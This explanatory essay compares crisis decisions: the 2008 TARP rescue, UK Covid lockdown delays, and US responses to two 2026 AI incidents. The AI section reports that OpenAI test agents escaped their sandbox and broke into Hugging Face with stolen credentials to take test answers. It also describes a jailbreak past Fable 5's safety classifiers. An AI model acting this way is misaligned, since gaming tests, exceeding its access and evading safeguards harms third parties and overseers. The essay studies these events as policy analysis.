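One view is that the Treasury improvised and that this made the panic worse. Swagel describes "chronic disorganization" inside the department and says that nearly every action had some effect officials had not properly foreseen. When the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, for example, banks complained that they could no longer compete for savings. To get money for the rescue, Paulson and Bernanke had to tell the country that disaster was close, which Swagel thinks helped to frighten families and firms into cutting their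 spending. In a survey of more than 1,000 American households that December, 80% said the government's interventions had made them less confident about investing, though many had just lost a lot of money and may not have been fair judges. In April 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), set up to monitor the rescue, was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

The other verdict is that Congress passed a broad law that let officials correct a mistake. The law defined troubled assets as mortgages and anything based on them, plus any other financial instrument that the Treasury secretary, after consulting the head of the Fed, thought it necessary to buy for stability. He only had to notify Congress in writing (Congressional Budget Office, 2024). Kashkari told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the Treasury expected to get only one chance, so it designed the law "to allow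 us basically to do whatever we needed to do".

If the law had covered only mortgages, Paulson would have had to return to Congress in the second week of October, after a first request that had taken 13 days and failed once. Swagel is also sure that an open request to buy stakes in banks would have won no Republican votes in the House. By then, other people could see that buying assets alone was too weak a remedy. Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* (2008), an essay finished on 9 October, urged the Treasury to put capital into banks as well. Under a narrower law, officials might have agreed with this advice but lacked the power to follow it.

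The final cost seems to support the second verdict. The Congressional Budget Office found that the Treasury paid out $444 billion and lost $31 billion. Support for financial institutions gained $9 billion, even after a $15 billion loss on AIG. Help with mortgages cost $31 billion and help for carmakers $12 billion, while other investments gained $3 billion. Swagel had become the office's director by then and signed the report, but most of its figures came from the White House budget office.

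But a low cost is weak evidence of a good decision. In April 2009 the same office had expected the government to lose $356 billion, according to CRFB's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*, so the government took a large risk that turned out well. The total also leaves out the risks the Fed and the FDIC took, and it can't show whether a better policy would have saved more jobs or homes.

The case for broad powers rests more on what officials knew in October 2008. Within days, they had evidence that the panic was getting worse. They also had a second option they had already discussed, and colleagues who had doubted the first one from the start. Jester and his co-authors had pressed for broad authority because of those doubts. Paulson then went back to an option he had rejected, a step that Janis found failing groups neglect. Broad powers would have been much less useful if Paulson had had no alternative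 ready or had not admitted that he needed one.

Such powers can also be used for purposes other than the intended one. The Bush administration used this law to support carmakers, which Swagel calls "straightforwardly political". Zingales saw the House's first vote as a high point of American democracy, because members refused to sign a blank cheque. The law that passed was better. It left the choice of remedy open, but it released only half of the money at first, dropped the ban on court review, and created a special inspector general and the oversight panel.

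Both verdicts are largely right. The law's breadth let the Treasury change course in ten days. Much of the confusion came from poor preparation and explanation, which a narrower law would not have prevented. When the Treasury announced on 14 October that it would buy shares, it could have published a page explaining why banks now needed capital more urgently than a buyer for their mortgages, and what would lead it to drop the auctions. Investors would then have had some warning of Paulson's announcement on 12 November.

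## How the UK government decided during Covid-19

In 2020 the British government took two months to get from the first meeting of its emergency scientific advisers to a national lockdown, whereas in October 2008 the US Treasury changed its remedy for the banking panic within ten days. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the former judge Heather Hallett, examined the British decisions made in those two months and afterwards in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), with evidence from 166 witnesses. She concluded that all four of the UK's governments had done too little, too late.

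### From the first warnings to lockdown

The government assembles a new Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) for each emergency. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, called its first meeting on the new virus for 22 January and chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Scientists soon realized that the virus was making far more people seriously ill in China than officials there reported, and that it had spread abroad. All four governments knew that up to 80% of the population might catch it in a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the day of publication.

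Ministers partly relied on assurances that the country was ready. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told Downing Street that his department could cope. Markson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports that Hallett found his assurances unjustified and criticized the department's top official, Chris Wormald, for not correcting them. The main plan was a 2011 strategy for pandemic flu. Hancock conceded in his witness statement, quoted in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023), that there was "no book or report to pull off a shelf".

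Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, remembered people "laughing at the Italians" (Echo Live, *Matt Hancock had ‘nuclear levels’ of overconfidence, says ex-civil servant*). Neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the February school holiday (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes*), and Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a COBR meeting on the virus until 2 March.

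At first the government tried only to slow the spread of the virus. It tested few people, so it did not know how many were infected. By 13 March it was clear that the true number was several times higher than officials had thought, and that the epidemic could overwhelm hospitals. That weekend Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, worked on a new strategy with him and a few staff. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reports that one insider wrote "WE ARE NOT READY". On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from others and to stay at home if anyone in their household was ill. A week later it ordered everyone to stay at home.

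According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, a lockdown was already unavoidable by the time the government first considered one. The week between the government's advice to the public on 16 March and the lockdown order on 23 March was too short to show whether the advice was working, because most people infected that week would not have needed a hospital until later. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, thinks that if the government had given the same advice earlier, it could have measured the effect, and the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. She does not criticize the order itself, because by then ministers had clear advice that deaths would be unacceptably high without it.

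### What a week's delay cost

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates that about 23,000 (48%) fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020 if the lockdown had come a week earlier.

The estimate comes from a computer model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Imperial's *COVID-19 in England* seems to describe an earlier version of the model, which simulates how the virus spreads in the community, hospitals and care homes. The team fitted this version to data on deaths, tests, hospital patients, social contacts and antibodies, and estimated that starting the lockdown a week sooner would have reduced deaths by 57%, from 36,700 to 15,700. The 95% interval for the lower number was 8,900 to 26,800, so an earlier lockdown could have avoided between about 10,000 and 28,000 deaths.

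The Inquiry wrote in its executive summary that modelling had "established" the 48% reduction. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this overstated the certainty. The regulator had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the advice of 16 March and the order of 23 March a week earlier. The estimate therefore can't show how much of the benefit would have come from making the restrictions compulsory sooner. Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, agreed in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive. He stood by the conclusion that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, because Hallett had based that conclusion on all the evidence and not on one model.

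Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, went further and accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average. But we can't infer from an average over many lockdowns what would have happened if one country had introduced all its measures earlier, while infections were growing fast.

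A better reason to doubt the exact number is that, as Hallett notes, epidemic models typically assume people behave the same way until a government intervenes. In reality, people's behaviour changed a lot, often unpredictably. People might also have been less willing to stay at home a week earlier, when fewer had died. The true number could be well below 23,000, but delaying while the epidemic was growing so fast almost certainly led to more deaths.

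Delay can also make a lockdown longer. Suppose infections double every four days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it. If the government waits a week, infections double 1.75 times, to about 3.4 times their earlier level. Reversing that rise takes 1.75 halvings, so a government that waits a week to protect the economy would have to keep it closed for about three and a half weeks longer.

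The harm from waiting depends on the doubling time, as in the earlier example of the malicious program spreading among banks. Vallance wrote in his private notes in July 2020 that Johnson struggled with the concept of doubling times and "just couldn't get it".

### Whether the government learned by autumn

On 4 July 2020 the government lifted most restrictions in England, although its advisers had warned this was risky. None of the UK's four governments had done much planning for a second wave, which scientists had predicted from early in the pandemic. By September cases were rising again, and ministers now had far more tests and better data than in the first wave.

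One option was a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down before they got out of control. A Treasury paper for the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, called this "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly". It did not analyse what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that there were too many unknowns for reliable predictions. This is a fair reason not to give a precise figure, but the paper was emphatic about the cost of a circuit breaker, which was subject to the same unknowns. Even a rough calculation of how quickly infections would double without a lockdown and halve during one would have shown Sunak that a later lockdown might have to be longer.

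On 20 September Johnson met with dissenting scientists, including Heneghan, and with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. That autumn the government relied on weaker measures, such as a limit of six people at social gatherings and tiered local restrictions, which Hallett thought were unlikely to work. England went into a second lockdown on 5 November. Hallett concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened it, or possibly prevented it.

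Johnson wavered over whether to impose a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, and BBC News reports the Inquiry's finding that his indecision let the virus keep spreading quickly. Nobody knew in September that Britain would start vaccinating people in December, and without a vaccine a short lockdown might only have postponed infections. That was a reason to decide against the lockdown and say what would change that decision, rather than to waver.

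The government made much the same mistake in December. Alpha, a more infectious variant, was spreading from Kent, but all four governments only abandoned their plans to relax the rules for Christmas when infections reached critical levels. Another lockdown followed in January 2021. Hallett called the repeated failings "inexcusable". When the Delta variant appeared that spring, the governments did delay lifting restrictions, to give the vaccination programme more time.

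### Why decisions came late

Threat-rigidity and stress explain little about ministers' decisions in February 2020, because both begin when people feel threatened, and ministers mostly did not. They relied on a familiar flu plan out of complacency. They were under pressure in March, but by then they had lost the time they needed.

The scientific advice was too narrow, partly because the government had not told the scientists clearly what it was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, a member of SAGE's modelling group, said the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers were unlikely to ask for an option their advisers had not worked out. This resembles premature closure, except that nobody had deliberately rejected a lockdown. The Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry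 report* points out that Hallett found that scientists, including Vallance, were wrong to advise against an early lockdown. Ministers were therefore not solely to blame for the delay.

Hallett treats groupthink among the advisers as a danger but does not show that it caused the delay. Vallance admitted a tendency to appoint scientists who were already known. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, thought two London institutions dominated the modelling group and that this made its advice less robust. SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse said this might have given "an impression of groupthink".

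This falls far short of Janis's standard, which requires nearly all the symptoms of groupthink. The problem looks more like a hidden profile, since some scientists held views that did not always reach ministers. But Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, reasonably defended the consensus by arguing that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which scientist to listen to and end up relying on one person. Agreeing on a common view took at most two days, by one participant's estimate, so it can't explain weeks of delay. Hallett would keep the method but have the minutes state how confident the group is.

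Ministers were also badly placed to challenge their advisers. MacNamara said many of them were not confident they could understand technical material, and they dealt with SAGE almost entirely through Vallance and Whitty. At half of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April, speakers used some version of the phrase "following the science". The phrase obscured ministers' responsibility to weigh scientific advice against other considerations. From 16 March four ministerial groups oversaw the response, but Hancock chaired the one on healthcare, so he led the scrutiny of his own department. The full Cabinet did not discuss the first lockdown until after it was announced to the public, and it learned of the second only a few hours before the public did.

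A government that moves decisions to a small group usually hears fewer views but can act faster, yet Johnson's government heard fewer views and was still slow. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had tried to delegate to the four groups, but that many decisions were so difficult and sensitive that "in the end they had to come to me". Those decisions then depended on Johnson, who often changed his mind, a habit the Institute for Government calls "oscillation". His meeting with dissenting scientists partly resembled multiple advocacy, but hearing opposing views helps only if the leader then chooses between them. Hallett thinks Johnson might have decided more easily and acted earlier if he had used the Cabinet properly.

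She also found a culture in Downing Street in which the loudest voices prevailed and other views, particularly those of women, were often ignored, according to Fosse 107's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of Covid pandemic threat*. MacNamara recalled that the few women at meetings sat in the back row or had to turn their cameras off. In such a group, influence depends on confidence rather than knowledge, and facts that only quieter people know are easily lost. The Inquiry found, for example, that ministers and advisers gave little thought to how lockdowns would affect domestic abuse. Johnson accepted that too many meetings were male-dominated but denied that he had made decisions without considering their effect on women.

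### Four governments with similar advice

Nobody can say how much each of these faults contributed to the delay, but the UK's four governments offer a rough comparison. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control their own health policy. All three relied heavily on SAGE's advice, although nobody from the Welsh government attended its meetings until 11 February and Northern Ireland was not invited to the first one. In March 2020 they let the UK government lead and all four locked down together, but that autumn the four governments acted separately.

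| Government | How it decided | Action in autumn 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, for England | Small groups around Johnson | Weak restrictions and no circuit breaker | National lockdown from 5 November |
| Scotland | A small group led by the first minister, Nicola Sturgeon | Strict local restrictions, introduced quickly | Slower growth in cases and no nationwide lockdown that autumn |
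| Wales | Full Cabinet, mostly by consensus | Two-week "firebreak" from 23 October, 18 days after advice to tighten restrictions | Highest age-adjusted death rate of the four from August to December |
| Northern Ireland | A politically divided executive | Four-week circuit breaker from 16 October, despite advice that six weeks were needed | One-week extension, then a week without restrictions that coincided with a 25% rise in cases |

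Wales arguably had the best procedure of the UK's governments, but one of the worst results. Baroness Hallett, who chaired the Covid inquiry, praised the Welsh Cabinet for hearing a range of views. She criticized Scotland's First Minister, Nicola Sturgeon, for settling important matters in informal "Gold Command" meetings without formal minutes, yet Scotland acted faster than Wales. Speed seems to have mattered more in autumn 2020 than how many people took part in the decision.

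Four cases can't prove this, and the governments did not all start from the same position. England had lifted its restrictions faster over the summer than the other three. But the Welsh case shows that a cabinet can consult widely and still wait too long. In Northern Ireland, however, ministers could not agree, and restrictions stopped and started.

### Why haste was the smaller problem

Part of Johnson's defence was that the virus had taken the government by surprise. A lawyer's closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) rejected three of his arguments: that Britain had done better than some people predicted, that the government had not known early enough that people without symptoms could spread the virus, and that the epidemic in early March was further advanced than the government had realized.

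The last two arguments are partly convincing for early March, because Britain was testing so few people. They are weaker for February, since ministers already knew the worst case and did not need exact case numbers to start planning. They hardly apply to the autumn. Hancock also argued that even with a perfect plan, his department would have had to move staff from other work to the pandemic. This is probably true, but a plan could have specified whom to move and when.

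Haste caused some harm. The four governments began the first lockdown with no strategy for ending it, and they had not looked closely enough at what it would do to children and vulnerable people. Soon afterwards, the Cabinet Office moved staff from its Race Disparity Unit to other pandemic work, just before it became clear that people from some ethnic minorities were more likely to die. But ministers were rushed in March largely because they had not prepared in February. They could have planned a lockdown then while still hoping to avoid one, since planning a lockdown costs very little compared with imposing it.

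The government then had the summer to prepare for the second wave. The Institute for Government called at the time for a rapid review, so that the government could learn from the spring before cases rose again. The findings of Hallett's public inquiry came five years later, and the Institute considers such inquiries a slow and expensive way to learn lessons.

The government was able to act quickly and still take some care. *Decision making in a crisis*, which the Institute published in August 2020, criticized the lack of a long-term strategy but praised the chancellor's economic support measures. Those measures had clear objectives, and officials had worked closely with the people who would use them. The Bounce Back Loans, whose fraud assessment came late, were an expensive exception.

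## How the US government responded to two AI incidents in 2026

In June 2026, about a day after hearing about a flaw in Claude Fable 5, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, the US government issued an order that made the model unavailable worldwide. The flaw was a jailbreak, a way of getting an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. By comparison, the British government took two months to order a lockdown. In July, Anthropic's rival OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another firm's computers. This time the White House monitored the situation while members of Congress proposed new laws.

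### From a phone call to a shutdown

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their own systems. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary testing framework, under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes compulsory licensing. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

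Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on computer security. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

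Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

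Anthropic says the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use the models. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both off for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organizations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, but Mythos 5 went only to American organizations that the government had approved (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*,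 2026).

### Who decided, and on what evidence

NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relies on reports by Politico and Reuters, names seven officials who took part in the talks: Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Jeffrey Kessler (who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau) and three White House staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke for the company. None of the seven came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, although its staff may have advised them.

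Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He denied that it was based on a phone call and cited "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI does not seem to have published any assessment from before the order. The only finding attributed to it is in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

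The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The company had a strong commercial motive to reach this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a coalition of security experts also argued that weaker models had the same issue.

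An engineer could have made this comparison on Friday afternoon by giving Amazon's prompts to a few other models. If those models had all found the same flaws, officials would have known that removing Fable 5 would not take away attackers' ability to find them.

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and the names of the people who prepared them. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability. The questions in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), are a fair list of what outsiders would need to know to judge the order.

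### Why a rule about foreigners removed the models for everyone

Export controls normally stop goods and technology from leaving the country. Under the American "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as sending it to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter therefore covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

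Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the only safe way to comply immediately was to block Americans too. If a model had 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign, a check that caught 99% of the foreign users would still let 600,000 through, and each could be a violation.

The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used a type of letter that privately tells one company it needs a licence. He cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by countries including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals and did not explain which uses he meant. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the model's code or the numbers that make it work. The government could reply that a foreign company might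 use millions of answers to train a copy, but its own rules do not count potential access to a technology as a release.

Lutnick's choice fits the tendency to use familiar tools under threat, but he had few other options. In January 2025 Trump had revoked an executive order that included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety-test results, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out.

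### Two accounts of the same Friday

The officials' version comes partly from unnamed officials and partly from a post on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes the post. Anthropic's version comes from people close to the company and from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

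| | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hours of requests to cooperate, with export controls as a last resort | A call at 1 p.m., a 90-minute deadline and no earlier sign of a national security concern |
| Reasons given | A trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak | No details in the letter, and only spoken evidence of a jailbreak |
| Seriousness | The jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | It exposed minor, already known flaws that other models could also find |
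| Response | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | A narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use |

The two versions conflict less than they appear to, because officials may count every call since early Friday as a request to cooperate, while Anthropic counts from the first explicit threat. In both versions, the company did not withdraw the models when officials asked. The letter arrived nearly three hours after the deadline, so Anthropic had somewhat longer than 90 minutes in practice. The versions still contradict each other on whether the company had heard of a national security concern before 1 p.m., which records of the morning's calls could settle.

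Officials' apparent silence about suspected Chinese access may matter more than how long they waited. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. If true, this was the best reason to act quickly. According to Nolan, an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could have searched its records for such a group that afternoon.

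### How the June order scores

The dispute over diagnosis is about what a successful jailbreak proves. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got into this safety margin and no further. Officials could reasonably answer that someone who gets that far with a model this powerful may soon get further. That was a good reason to keep testing, but not evidence that anyone had got further. On the public evidence, officials mistook a minor bypass for a major one, though they may have had classified evidence that would change this conclusion.

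The order was poorly suited to stopping a jailbreak because it restricted access by nationality, and a jailbreak works for any user. If Anthropic had been able to obey the order exactly, an American criminal could have gone on using Fable 5. The order stopped the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not follow it as written. It also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to repair their systems, although Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, not Mythos 5's. Anthropic fixed the fault by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

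Anthropic shut both models down in under five hours, so a full shutdown was feasible, but barring only foreigners from using them was not. Officials also reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

The administration seemed inconsistent in leaving other models available that could apparently do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. An official told Axios that those models fell below the bar set by Mythos. That standard concerns a model's general ability rather than the jailbreak, and companies had not seen it before the order. The order to Anthropic was also in tension with two policies that Trump had adopted that month. The executive order of 2 June had presented government testing as voluntary, although its clause on licensing did not prevent Lutnick from using a different law. A presidential memorandum of 5 June had directed agencies to ensure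 that no company could disable AI systems on which American forces depend. A week later, the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using its models for their own security.

The last test is whether the government stated what would end the restriction. Sacks wrote that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem, but he did not say what would count as a fix. Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks later it was still unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government. Lutnick could, for example, have promised to lift the controls once CAISI's staff had tried Amazon's technique 100 times and succeeded no more than once.

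The first weekend of the shutdown is easier to justify than the two weeks that followed. Suppose officials saw a 5% chance that attackers would use the jailbreak before Monday to do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss would be $500 million, and a three-day shutdown might well cost less. But this argument depends on Fable 5 giving attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Once engineers had tried the same prompts on other models, officials needed a new reason to continue the shutdown.

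Officials might also have found a less drastic measure for those three days. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic now passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They could have asked the company to do the same with every request related to computer security until Monday. Some attackers would have disguised their requests as ordinary programming, but hospitals and companies could have kept using Fable 5 for other work.

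### Haste or an old quarrel

A rival explanation is that the administration was already hostile to Anthropic and used the jailbreak as a pretext. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American business. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of caution about national security.

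Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but he would presumably have denied it even if there was one. There is better evidence in the government's treatment of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which it had no need to restrain if it only wanted to punish Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, an advocacy group critical of Trump, argues that his record of retaliation leaves little reason to trust his motives, but it concedes that another administration might have acted similarly.

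A third explanation, that officials were worried about foreign access, fits the order's odd design better than haste or hostility does. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, and one of them was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to the company says it quickly cut off one such firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

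If officials were mainly worried about foreign access, a ban on foreign nationals would make sense. That worry would also explain why Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organizations, and why Kessler spoke of "dissemination". The order would then rate better on diagnosis and remedy, but the government would have given Anthropic and the public a misleading reason for it. Anthropic spent two weeks fixing a jailbreak that may have been only part of the problem.

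These explanations can all be partly true. Amazon's warning probably gave officials an opportunity to adopt a measure that some of them already wanted. Mistrust made them less likely to believe Amodei, who knew the model better than anyone else in the talks but also had the most to lose. Haste best explains why the order lacked a published test and a clear condition for ending it, because an official acting purely out of spite could have taken an extra day to add them.

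### An attack that was already over

In July OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse dangerous tasks. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through the company's research network until they reached a computer with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might have the test answers. They then used stolen passwords and other previously unknown flaws to take the answers from its database.

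Hugging Face's staff had already stopped the intrusion when OpenAI contacted them. The staff found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, but saw no sign that anyone had altered the public models, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

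Two days later a White House official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). This response to a real attack was mild compared with the shutdown of Fable 5 over a demonstration. But an emergency order could have stopped little by then, because the attack was over and OpenAI had cut off its researchers' access to the prototype. Export controls would have been useless, because the fault lay in OpenAI's own testing network, not in anything it offered to foreigners.

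If monitoring meant relying on what OpenAI chose to publish, it became harder to defend as the days went on. On 28 July the company added that its models had also got into four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. In early August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorized actions in its tests too. The US government could have asked every leading developer to pause hacking tests on networks with any route to the internet until independent engineers had checked them. A pause would have addressed the fault without taking a product away from the public. Officials may have made such requests privately.

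### What the AI Kill Switch Act would have covered

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the sponsors had not written it in a rush after the attack. They nevertheless presented it as a response to both the attack and the Fable 5 episode, in which, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

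The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to cut off individual users or shut a system down completely. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Ignoring an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

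The sponsors argued that developers might be unable to stop a dangerous system and that the government had no clear power to make them. The government's awkward use of export law in June makes the second claim convincing. The first does not describe what went wrong in July, when OpenAI could presumably have stopped its models at any time but did not notice soon enough what they were doing.

The bill might not have applied to the attack. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and OpenAI's models were taking a test. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) pointed this out within days. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the models left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled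 environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a plausible defence.

It fits the Fable 5 case even less well. The incidents that would allow an emergency order are:

- interference with an instruction to shut down
- concealment by the AI system from people monitoring it
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage
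- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

A jailbreak alone is none of these, and the bill's exclusion for tests would cover the red-teaming by Amazon's researchers. The secretary could also act only after an incident, not when one seemed imminent. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick would probably still have used the export rules. Two small amendments would help: ending the exclusion for tests once a system leaves its test environment, and allowing a short-term order when there is strong evidence that an incident is imminent.

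The bill is more feasible than the June order. Anthropic showed that a large company can shut down models on its own servers within hours. The bill also has officials consider gentler steps, such as disabling one capability or returning users to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Choosing among these steps would take technical staff whom the department might not have. Exercises on AI crises have also exposed a shortage of such staff. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, which is fine for learning lessons but too slow for an emergency, since damage that doubled every day would grow more than 32,000-fold (2^15) in that time.

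The bill is also more consistent, because it would hold all companies above the thresholds to public rules and require a report to Congress on every order. But it would not cover a smaller company with an equally dangerous model. It would also leave the export-control powers in place, so an official who disliked the bill's safeguards could still use them to send a private letter.

The text's main gap is in how a shutdown order would end. It does not require an order to state the conditions for lifting it. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and could also go to a federal appeals court, but the shutdown would continue while the secretary decided. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would be denied.

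### Questions without a law

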